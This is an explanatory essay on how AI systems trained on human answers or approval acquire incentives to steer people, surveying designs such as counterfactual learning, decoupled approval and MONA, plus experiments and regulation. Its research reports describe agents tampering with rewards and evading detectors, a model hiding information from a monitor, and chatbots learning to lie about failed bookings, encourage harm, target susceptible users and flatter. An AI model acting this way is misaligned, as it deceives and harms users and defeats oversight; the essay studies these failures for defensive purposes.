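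$$P(R \mid \eta_\pi, \mu) = \sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid \pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h_n, \rho)$$

The AI's actual policy does not appear on the right-hand side. Its real conversations matter only as evidence about the environment, including how people would have answered under the default. The construction works for any learning process, however riggable. In the parent example, if the default is to ask the mother, the child's goal is whatever the mother would say, and asking the father instead no longer changes it.

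For the woman considering brain emulation, the default might be a printed question that she reads alone. The AI would then pursue the answer she would have given to that question, so it would have no reason to describe emulation to her as a cure for death. But if she has no settled view, the printed wording determines her answer. Counterfactual learning takes the choice of wording away from the AI and gives it to whoever writes the default.

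### Three ways to go wrong in a small grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated four-by-three grid. An agent starts next to a pile of money and a stethoscope. Its father is one square away and its mother is two squares away. Reaching the money gives a reward of 10 under the banker reward function, reaching the stethoscope gives 1 under the doctor function, and each step subtracts 0.1 under both.

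The standard agent adopts the career named by the first parent it visits. Before that, its goal is an equal mixture of the two functions. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk straight to the mother, so its goal is whatever she would say. The researchers trained both agents by trial and error, 1,000 times in each setting, and took the mother's answer as the correct goal.

| What the parents would say | Counterfactual agent | Standard agent, by its own count | Standard agent, by the mother's answer |
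|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Both doctor | 0.9 | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.0 | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| The same career, banker or doctor equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, both agents know in advance what each parent would say. The counterfactual agent takes one step to the money. The standard agent knows its mother would say banker, but banking becomes its goal only once it has heard her say so. It walks to her and back, which takes five steps instead of one, and this pointless question lowers its score by 0.4 points.

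When both parents would say doctor, the standard agent asks neither of them. Asking would replace its mixed goal with the doctor function, under which it could earn little reward. It goes straight for the money instead and counts a reward of half of 10, minus 0.1 for the step. Judged by either parent's answer, it has earned nothing and lost 0.1. A ban on manipulative questions would not catch this agent because it asks no questions.

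When all four combinations are equally likely, the standard agent asks the father because he is nearer. It averages 5.2 when the parents agree, which is half the time, and gets −0.3 when they disagree, because it fetches the wrong object. Its overall average is 2.45. The counterfactual agent makes the longer trip to the mother and gets 5.0.

The 2.45 depends on treating the mother as the authority. If the default had been to ask the father, the standard agent would have followed the right parent every time. The −0.1 is better evidence of a defect, since the parents were unanimous. In the bottom row, the counterfactual agent also asks the father, because his answer reveals what the mother would say. It can gather evidence wherever that is easiest, and gains nothing by choosing a source for the answer that source will give. However, these agents knew the probability of every reply, which an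 AI dealing with real people would have to estimate.

### Tracing the incentive through a diagram

Causal influence diagrams, which auditors can use to look for incentives, can also show that a design gives the AI no reason to interfere with its goal. If no path of arrows runs from the AI's decisions through a person's answer to the reward, the AI can't increase its reward by influencing the answer. If every path from the answer to a reward passes through the AI's own later decisions, the AI's only reason to influence the answer is to make it more informative. The diagrams can't prove that an incentive exists, because an arrow marks only a possible effect.

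*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) used these diagrams to compare several designs. In its running example, an agent should push diamonds into a goal area, but its reward function mistakenly rewards it for rocks. Visiting the user corrects the function, but the agent can also change it by stepping on certain floor tiles. An ordinary agent gets the most reward by making the function reward both rocks and diamonds, then collecting everything.

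In one alternative, direct learning, the agent's reward depends on what the user really wants, which the agent can't observe and must infer from the user's answers. An answer can affect the reward only by changing what the agent later decides to do, so the agent gains from an informative answer but not from a convenient one. It visits the user as soon as it can. In the other, the envelope construction, the agent predicts how the user would have set the reward function if the agent had just walked over and stayed there, and concludes that it should collect diamonds.

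Both results assume that certain arrows are missing from the diagram. One assumption is that the user's answers affect the world only through the agent. That is doubtful in a conversation about values, because a user who says she would accept emulation may tell her family or feel bound by her answer.

An AI with no reason to steer the answers still has an incentive to get informative ones, and it may press people for them. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates the user. Such an agent has no reason to favour any particular answer, but it could still threaten someone who would rather not discuss her death at all, so a ban on coercion would still be needed.

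Direct learning also requires the designer to specify how people's answers relate to their wishes, because the agent never observes the wishes and so cannot learn this from data alone. If the designer assumes that people always answer more or less rationally, the agent will misread answers that it has distorted. The counterfactual design avoids this difficulty, but it works only if the agent can learn how the user behaves and if the same causes would operate in the imagined case. Both designs can need a lot of computation. Everitt and colleagues worked out their example on paper and left experiments to later research.

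### Rating one action while taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied she is. If the assistant is trained on her ratings, it may learn to make her easier to satisfy. To address this, the paper proposes changing which action each rating affects.

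At every step, the AI draws two actions independently from its current policy, performs one, and asks the user to rate the other. Her rating makes only the rated action more or less likely in future. If the performed action inflates her ratings, the inflated rating usually goes to a different action.

To see why this works, let $k$ be the action the AI asks about, $\delta(s,k)$ the user's true approval of it in situation $s$, and $c$ the distortion caused by the action the AI performed. The term $\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)$ is the adjustment that makes $k$ more likely. The average change in the policy is

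$$\mathbb{E}[(\delta(s,k) + c)\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)] = \mathbb{E}[\delta(s,k)\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi(k \mid s)]$$

The distortion splits off as a separate product because the AI drew the two actions independently. The last factor in that product is always zero, since the probabilities of all actions add up to one and raising some lowers others. So on average, the AI learns what it would have learned from honest ratings. For example, if flattery adds three points to whatever the user rates that day, it adds three whether the user rates cooking, tidying or flattery, so their ratings relative to one another don't change.

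Uesato and colleagues tried this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The world stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, without separate draws | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Agent trained on secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

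The agents in the two approval rows were trained with policy gradients. With Q-learning, another learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. The agent trained on secure feedback had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is roughly how often an agent disturbs them without a motive. Most of the improvement came from using approval. Approval covers an action's long-term consequences, so these agents consider only the rating of the current step and have no reason to seek out blocks to push. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. A standard agent penalized for detected tampering learned to evade the detector and tampered in 84% of episodes.

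Each figure is an average of only two training runs, and a program supplied the approval. A human judge would have to rate actions that the AI did not take and foresee their consequences. The proof also assumes that the distortion is the same whatever the AI asks about, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings. Decoupling still worked in their simulation, which did not strictly meet this condition. Persuasion violates the assumption more seriously. A speech in praise of cooking raises the owner's rating of cooking but not of tidying, so the distortion doesn't cancel out.

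### Scoring actions as if the person had not changed

A designer can also leave the person's opinions out of the calculation. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by influencing it on purpose. They remove any gain a system could get from changing those beliefs, rather than trying to specify which beliefs it should encourage.

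Let $\mathbf{Z}$ stand for the delicate part, here the person's views, and $\bar a$ for a default action such as saying nothing. The training scores each possible action $a$ by

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}$$

which is the total reward if the AI takes $a$ and then follows its policy $\pi$, while the person's views stay as they would have been under the default. The only effects that count are those that reach the reward by some other path.

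Suppose the household robot gets 10 points for cooking and 1 for tidying, and its owner would choose tidying if the robot said nothing. A speech about cooking would change her mind but waste time worth 1 point. An ordinary robot would score 9 for the speech and 1 for silence, so it gives the speech. Under the path-specific objective, the calculation holds her choice at tidying, so the speech scores 0, silence scores 1, and the robot says nothing.

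The robot gets no credit for changing her views, but it isn't trying to preserve them either, so its behaviour may still change them as a side effect, even systematically. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also need the delicate part to be stable, meaning that accidental influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut under random fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable in this sense, but acknowledge that proving stability is an unsolved problem. There is reason to doubt that moral views are stable, since changing the order of two cases altered the principles that professional philosophers endorsed.

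The method also needs a good model of the person. Beyond a single step, experiments cannot in general measure how much of an action's effect travels by each path, so the designer has to simulate how the person's views would have developed. Farquhar and colleagues used a simulated content recommender to show both the dangers and the opportunities of such approaches.

### Planning no further than people can judge

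An AI might steer a person over several steps, for example by spending a week winning their trust and then asking the question that sets its goal. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it credits each action with all the rewards that follow. *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) credits each action only with the reward from the current step.

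"Myopic" means that the AI is trained to maximise only its immediate reward. It would then have no foresight of its own, so an overseer supplies some by rating how useful each action is likely to be later. In situation $s_i$ the AI's policy is

$$\pi(s_i) = \operatorname{argmax}_\pi \left( r^I(s_i, \pi(s_i)) + r^A(s_i, \pi(s_i)) \right)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ the overseer's approval. The overseer must not wait to see how the action turned out, because the later result would then flow back into the reward. With a causal influence diagram, the paper proves that such an AI has an incentive to control its present situation, reward and approval, but no later ones. The week of winning trust therefore earns only what the overseer thinks of it at the time. This would also remove the incentive to cultivate reliance in Oberman's model of an AI adviser.

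The experiment closest to goal-setting used Google's small language model Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model first wrote tests for a programming task, then wrote a program that had to pass them. The graders checked that each test was correct but not that the tests covered the whole task. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, so a trivial program could pass. It earned high measured reward but did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did much better on the good tests. Each method was tested in ten training runs.

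MONA also prevented the unwanted strategy in two other settings. In one, a language model reviewing loan applications could encode the applicant's nationality to get it past a monitor. In the other, an agent in a grid could block a camera to score twice. When the approval depended on outcomes, multi-step cheating could return.

MONA does not prevent manipulation that works in one step, such as flattery, which its designers mention, or a leading question that gets an immediate yes. The AI also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about what an action will achieve. And it will not discover good strategies that people fail to understand, such as the move in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a blunder. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the day because they judged the risks from those systems too limited to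 justify giving up such strategies.

### What the designer gives up

Letting people correct a learning process while it runs tends to make it riggable, because a correction is one more human response that the AI might influence. The counterfactual design avoids this by making later corrections count for less. Suppose the woman discovers and reports a serious mistake in the printed question about emulation. If she would not have noticed it under the default policy, the AI has no reason to change its goal. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real update in this way. A direct learner may also ignore an update that it judges uninformative, and that judgment can be wrong if the designer gave it a poor model of how people answer.

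One suggested partial remedy is to build an agent that plans as if its learning process will never change, so that it has no reason to prevent or provoke a change. People can then step in and freeze its current goal. In the rocks-and-diamonds world, an agent that plans as if its reward function will never change neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and ends up gathering diamonds, whereas an agent that anticipates the change avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. The remedy depends on the assumptions about missing arrows, and it requires people to notice that something has gone wrong.

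Another drawback is having to define "asking" and "person" in advance. If the goal is what the owner would say when asked, the definitions have to settle whether a message her son types on her phone counts as her answer, and whether a nod at the AI's summary of her views does. Any gap in the definitions could let the AI produce an "answer" without consulting her.

The condition "if nobody had switched the AI on" needs the same care, because without the AI there might have been nobody to ask the question. One solution is to make the imagined case happen some of the time. Uesato and colleagues describe an earlier proposal by Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke for question-answering systems, in which an output that a human supervisor sees is never used as training feedback. For value elicitation, a designer could choose some people at random, give them a printed form before the AI has spoken to them,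 and let only those forms set the goal. This would work better for a goal that many people share than for one person's decision about her own life.

### When values change anyway

These designs work best if people have fixed wishes that the AI can discover or leave alone. But people's values change with age, illness and argument, and an AI that talks to someone for years will affect that person's values whether or not it has a reason to. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this.

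They gave the person a cognitive state, $\theta$, which covers preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how she judges events. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, $R_\theta$. The rule for how the world develops is

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

so the AI's action $a_t$ can change both the state of the world, $s$, and the person who judges it. If no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have, the problem is normatively ambiguous, and someone has to decide whose judgment counts.

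In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a recommender system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories. Bob now rates this −100 and would never want it. Once the system has converted him, he rates each further item 100 and would always want more. If the system adds up his rating at each moment, the total is −100 after the first step, 0 after the second and 100 after the third, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead converts him. Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look welcome, so the mathematics alone can't determine whether the earlier or the later Bob's ratings should have authority.

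Shorter planning would protect Bob, but it causes problems in other cases, such as clickbait. Clickbait brings an immediate reward but loses the user's trust later, so a system that plans one step ahead always chooses it, while one that plans further ahead would not. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people. Under MONA, the overseer has to foresee the loss of trust.

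They then compared eight objectives that a designer might choose.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores everything she objected to earlier |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old wishes |
| Natural shifts | The person as she would have developed without the AI | No credit for helping her develop further; some bad incentives remain |
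| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with her development held to its natural course | May leave the AI little to do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Clickbait, and a less capable system |
| Privileged reward | One reward function that the designer declares correct | The designer has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | Every person she could become | Often permits only inaction |

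The usual way of training chatbots on human preferences resembles the final-reward objective, because annotators judge a reply after reading it. A chatbot can therefore get higher ratings by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving things out. The path-specific method of Farquhar and colleagues resembles natural shifts.

Sticking to a person's initial wishes can also lead the AI to change what the person wants, even though it seems safe. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet. He hates the life, but the AI keeps pushing him to continue because his earlier self would have wanted it.

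ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. The letters UD stand for "unambiguous desirability", which requires that every reward function the person could come to have rates the AI's policy at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward under $R_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that cannot be improved for one possible self without making it worse for another. The AI may influence the person, but only in ways that all her possible selves accept. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only policy that passes.

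All eight objectives either gave the AI reasons for unwanted influence or made it so cautious that in many cases it did nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off. If designers let the AI act only where the benefit is beyond dispute, it may hardly act. They can instead decide for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable, but they then risk harmful influence when they are wrong. The examples are small and invented, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. However, the analysis also assumes that the designer knows every reward function and how each one changes. Real designers know much less, so their position is harder. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without any theory of which self should count.

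Imperfect emulation is a hard case for every entry in the table. The woman may refuse it today, while the emulation might be glad to exist. An AI that maximises final reward would count only the emulation's preference, and one that maximises initial reward would count only the woman's. ParetoUD would forbid the AI to go ahead, since one of them objects. But if the AI does nothing, the woman eventually dies, so the designer cannot treat inaction as a neutral baseline either.

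## Detect and penalise forbidden questioning

When an AI still gains from steering people's answers, a rule against steering works only if someone detects violations and penalises them by more than the AI gains. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on a chatbot trained to please its users. Users' reactions determined what the chatbot learned to do, so although it did not ask them about their values, it had the same incentive to steer them as an AI that gets its goal from people's answers to its questions.

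### A chatbot trained on thumbs up

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained language model from Meta. In most settings a second copy of the model played the user and rated each conversation from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the chatbot towards the first group and away from the second, then repeated the process with new conversations. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, suits real thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback because it does not need two replies to the same message.

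They built four settings, with about 128,000 different opening messages in all.

| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as drinking or stealing | To encourage the wish |
| Booking help | Good news about a booking, although the booking tool always failed and the user couldn't see this | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
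| Advice on a first harmful act, such as trying cigarettes | A user who went ahead and had a good experience | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To endorse even extreme views |

Before this training, the model behaved well almost everywhere, though it sometimes gave bad advice and already tended to agree with people about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards mentioned she might take medicines from work and sell them. The trained chatbot called the plan clever, described it as borrowing, and advised her to keep an eye on the inventory so nobody would notice.

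The booking setting is the closest to forbidden questioning. When a booking failed, the chatbot sometimes asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. The question contains no threat or false statement, and a considerate travel agent might ask it. The chatbot learned to ask it because users who give up on a trip don't complain about the failed booking.

### When only two users in a hundred are susceptible

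In the first experiments every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed two kinds of user and gave the chatbot a short profile of each user. Those described as gullible or heavily dependent on the chatbot rewarded it for encouraging their harmful wishes, while those described as independent did not. Even when only 2% of users were gullible or dependent, the chatbot learned to encourage harm with them and to behave properly with everyone else.

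A little arithmetic shows why a small minority is enough. Suppose a harmful reply gains $g$ points with a susceptible user and loses $l$ points with anyone else, and that a share $p$ of users are susceptible. An AI that cannot tell them apart profits from harmful replies only if

$$p\,g > (1 - p)\,l$$

At 2%, the gain would have to be more than 49 times the loss. An AI that can tell them apart benefits whenever $g$ is positive, however small $p$ is.

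In a follow-up, half the users were susceptible, and the profiles differed only in that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the susceptible users faster than when their profiles called them gullible, perhaps because that word had made it more careful. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, and the chatbot had to find out during the conversation which kind of user it had. It did harm in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

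A rule against personalisation would therefore have to cover more than stored profiles, because an AI that can adapt to what someone has just told it may learn the withheld information in a few exchanges. Checks that rely on averages also miss the targeting. A designer who reads a random sample of 50 conversations has about a one in three chance of seeing no susceptible user.

### Safety data and a judge

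Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first added standard safety examples, which show a model what harmless replies look like, to each round of training. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

The second remedy was a filter. A different language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and vetoed the harmful ones, so that the chatbot could not learn from them however much the user had liked them. The researchers tried four versions:

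- a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour
- a written list of principles to judge by
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with a veto for anything above 2
- the general instruction again, with the vetoed replies used as examples of what to avoid

The last version comes closest to a penalty. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best, and combining their features did not reliably bring the benefits of each.

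With the filter in place, the booking chatbot no longer learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, but instead learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. The researchers had told the judge that users could not see the booking tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive, but this made little difference.

Invented numbers make the problem easier to see. Say that admitting the error earns the chatbot 2 points, discouraging the user earns 6, and lying earns 9. A judge that vetoes every lie removes the 9, and discouragement becomes the most rewarding option left. Suppose the designer also sets a penalty of $c$ points for discouragement, and the judge catches it with probability $q$. Discouragement stops paying when

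$$6(1 - q) - c\,q < 2, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > \frac{4}{6 + c}$$

For a 10-point penalty to work, the judge has to catch a quarter of violations. A harsher penalty lowers that share but does more damage each time the judge wrongly penalises an acceptable question. No penalty is large enough to prevent discouragement if the judge never recognises it as a violation. The detection rate may also fall during training, since replies that the judge misses keep earning points.

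The filter failed in two ways. In the booking and advice settings, the judge let subtle steering through. In the therapy and political settings, it removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, so the chatbot learned only from borderline cases that the judge had classified as harmless, yet it still produced harmful replies. So even a judge that applies its rule correctly to each example can leave a training set that produces the forbidden behaviour.

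### Tests that missed it

A developer could skip the judge during training and test the finished model instead. Williams and colleagues used published tests to check their chatbots for toxic language and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. The harmful chatbots often scored no worse than the original model. When only 2% of therapy users had been susceptible, the difference in scores disappeared. Adding safety data improved the scores but left the harm in the therapy setting largely unchanged, so a developer who relied on the tests would have wrongly concluded that the remedy had worked.

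The tests missed the behaviour because they did not include the kind of user who triggered it. A language model reading the chatbot's training conversations could recognise the blatant cases in therapy and politics, but it often failed on the subtle ones. Only the developer can run this check, because outsiders do not have the training conversations.

Asking the chatbot to explain itself did not help much either. Williams and colleagues gave a trained model a private space to reason before it replied. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes after misreading what the user had written, and it was often willing to deceive people for their supposed benefit. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. An auditor who looked only for stated bad intentions would have found few. The researchers needed an extreme prompt to get detailed reasoning, and they caution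 that what a model writes may not reflect how it reaches its reply.

### How well the result holds up

These experiments show that training on approval can produce steering, but not how often it would in practice. The users were simulated, real booking tools usually work, and Williams and colleagues admit that their advice setting was unrealistic because harmful actions turned out well for the user. Llama-3-8B was a small model in 2024 and is now an old one, but the same behaviour appeared in three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest more than three times its size. The researchers also tried to train over conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and did not increase the harm, so slow manipulation over many exchanges remains largely untested in this work.

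Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) followed up with more models in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, and found that larger models tended to exploit susceptible users less in the therapy setting but more in the advice and political settings. They trained 11 models of between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters in adapted versions of these settings, with half the users in each susceptible. They then measured how much more harmful each model's replies became with susceptible users than with others. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation, the correlation between this gap and model size was −0.84 for therapy, +0.81 for advice and +0.72 for politics.

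To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled the therapy setting. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to break the link between model size and harm. The results came close to those in the therapy setting only when they also removed differences in writing style, such as a user's search for validation. Larger models apparently respond better to an explicit reason for caution and are better at picking up hints about what someone wants to hear. An interviewer with a record of a person's earlier messages would have plenty of such hints.

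Safety training provided some protection in the therapy setting. Two models without it exploited susceptible users about as much as the smallest chatbots did, although other chatbots of their size did little harm. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute this protection partly to their training method, which reinforces only replies that a model already produces fairly regularly. Williams and colleagues instead reinforced the best-rated replies from a large pool, which could include a single unusual harmful one.

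The protection could also fail late in training. One 4-billion-parameter model showed no increase in exploitation during the first half of training, then became more exploitative than the two smallest models. Its replies before training had shown no sign of this. Of seven published safety tests, only the sycophancy test was a good predictor, and mainly in the advice setting. A designer would have to repeat the checks throughout training, in the setting where the AI will ask its questions.

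All of this work again relied on simulated users and fairly small, old models. Eshuijs and colleagues confirmed that the model scoring harm agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. They did not check the model that played the users against humans, and a second language model agreed with it poorly. Their simulated users also rewarded harmless features, so a model could please people without encouraging harm. In the therapy and advice settings, for example, replies that asked the user a question tended to earn higher ratings.

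Researchers have since tried to penalise specific kinds of misconduct. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 that reduce deception, using either rewards designed for that purpose or signals from the model's self-monitoring. The paper extends this work to distortion and coercion. Deception is the easiest of the three to target because a judge can compare a statement with the facts, though the question about New York's weather would pass that comparison.

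### Human raters and a disputed experiment

For a time, the main evidence that training on approval misleads real people was *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They then paid people to judge the results, with a bonus for correct judgements. Thirty-five readers had three minutes per answer, and ten students had up to ten minutes per program. After the models were trained this way, people approved of their work more often, although it was hardly more correct, and accepted more of the wrong answers.

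| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward based on judgments of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models had become better at inventing plausible evidence and at writing programs that passed the simple checks people tend to run.

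Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) later cast doubt on the cause in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the code had cut the stories short, and estimated that the model lacked the information to answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward only arguments that sounded right. They reran one of the two story experiments with full stories, a newer model and a step for reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the original pattern, in which the model gained reward while becoming less accurate, disappeared. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance and the pattern did not return.

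Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the part with human judges. They accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and Carroll had worked on the chatbot experiments. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* (2025), a version of the reanalysis posted online, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argued that cutting long texts is common in practice and that real judges often lack time to read everything. But their 2024 paper had presented the set-up as standard without mentioning these features, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary training.

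The flaw may make the experiment more relevant to value elicitation than to reading tests. The model could not find the right answer and its judge could not recognise one, so the model could score only by sounding convincing. An AI is in a similar position when it faces a morally underdefined question and its reward depends on the person's approval.

### A written rule that did not stop a release

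OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, which the company later withdrew, shows that a written rule can fail in a real product. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy at the time. When the company designed its reward signals, it considered agreement with the Model Spec alongside correctness, safety and whether users liked the replies. The signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings then helped shift the balance between these qualities.

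OpenAI did not require models to pass a sycophancy test before release. Its safety tests, which could block a release, mainly covered harm by malicious users. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday began a full return to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trial results are good. OpenAI also reported that the model's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect. The simulated chatbots had used remembered details about their users much more harmfully.

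OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help with advice that people regret the next day, but it would not remove the incentive to influence them, as the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories showed.

### Rules that developers publish

Developers' published rules cover manipulation, mostly through broad standards. OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec tells the model never to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. It counts psychological manipulation, concealment of relevant facts and selective emphasis as steering, so the rule covers choosing thirty true claims that all favour one side. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude allows the model to change people's beliefs through evidence, demonstrations, sound arguments, and appeals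 to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. It adds that Claude is probably manipulating someone if it would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing them, or expects them to be upset on finding out.

Both rules cover much more than lies and threats, but they depend heavily on how the model views its own conduct. A model trained on approval may not represent its steering as an agenda, and the chatbot in the therapy experiment usually described its advice as help. It could have judged that it passed the disclosure test and still have told a smoker that there was no point in quitting. Outsiders who want to enforce these rules need evidence other than the model's own account, such as how its wording changes when a different answer would benefit it.

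Neither rule settles how an AI should word a question when every wording favours some answer. A developer could also restrict the AI to a fixed list of questions when the answers will be used to train it.

### The European prohibition

The EU's AI Act turns a similar standard into law. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it if several conditions hold together:

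1. The system uses subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

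The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025, so regulators and courts have had little time to settle what its conditions mean in practice. Since 2 August 2025, companies that breach it have been liable to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower maximum for small firms.

The second condition covers effect as well as aim, so it can apply to systems that learn to manipulate without anyone intending it. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 also state that the ban can cover manipulation a system learns in training. A company could not defend the therapy chatbot just by showing that it had aimed only to satisfy users.

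The other conditions are harder to meet when an AI asks about values. To establish the third, an authority has to know what the person would have decided otherwise, and for an underdefined question there may be no such fact. The fourth requires significant harm, but a leading question that shifts one person's stated preference may harm nobody at the time, even if an AI later acts on thousands of such answers. It would be hard to prove that any one question led to the eventual harm, especially if the answers were first used to train a reward model.

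Coercion also fits the ban poorly, since threatening to stop someone's medicines is neither subliminal nor necessarily deceptive. An authority could argue that the threat is a manipulative technique, but ordinary laws against threats seem more suitable. Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a person's social or economic situation, but it does not mention gullibility or dependence on a chatbot, the traits that distinguished the targets in the therapy experiment.

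The law can still influence designers, because a large fine gives a company reason to keep records of what its AI asked and to test for steering before release. But the fine comes only after someone has proved a violation, and the AI's training keeps rewarding any steering the company failed to notice.

### Keeping the letter of a rule

Better judges and tests would catch more violations, but Armstrong objects that this approach fails in principle against a sufficiently capable AI with bad aims. In *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?*, he imagines a superintelligent AI that wants to harm people but has to follow Shah's procedure. The AI would use all its ability to defeat the purpose of the requirement while following its wording. Unless the definition were perfect, he argues, the rule would only slow the AI down.

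Armstrong thinks indifference would be nearly as bad as malice. An AI whose only aim is to satisfy the feedback rule could fill the universe with "pseudo-humans" that always give it the feedback it needs. This would satisfy the rule without consulting anyone whose opinion matters. A designer could define "human" more carefully, but the AI would search for a gap in the new definition.

The booking experiment shows the same pattern on a small scale. The chatbot was neither hostile nor especially capable, and it did not need to understand the rule. Training favoured whatever pleased the user and got past the judge, and a few rounds produced a form of steering that did both. This supports Armstrong's view that optimisation finds gaps in a rule. It doesn't show that every rule has a gap worth exploiting, since a requirement to read out one fixed question leaves far less room for evasion than a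 ban on "harmful behaviour".

Byrnes's answer is an AI that checks its own plans against a learned concept of helpful conduct because it wants to comply, not to earn good grades. In the discussion, he suggested that the AI go ahead with a plan only if it bore less than a 1% resemblance to descriptions such as "the supervisor wouldn't like this" or "I'm changing my own motivation". Such an AI would drop the question about the weather because it would know its reason for asking.

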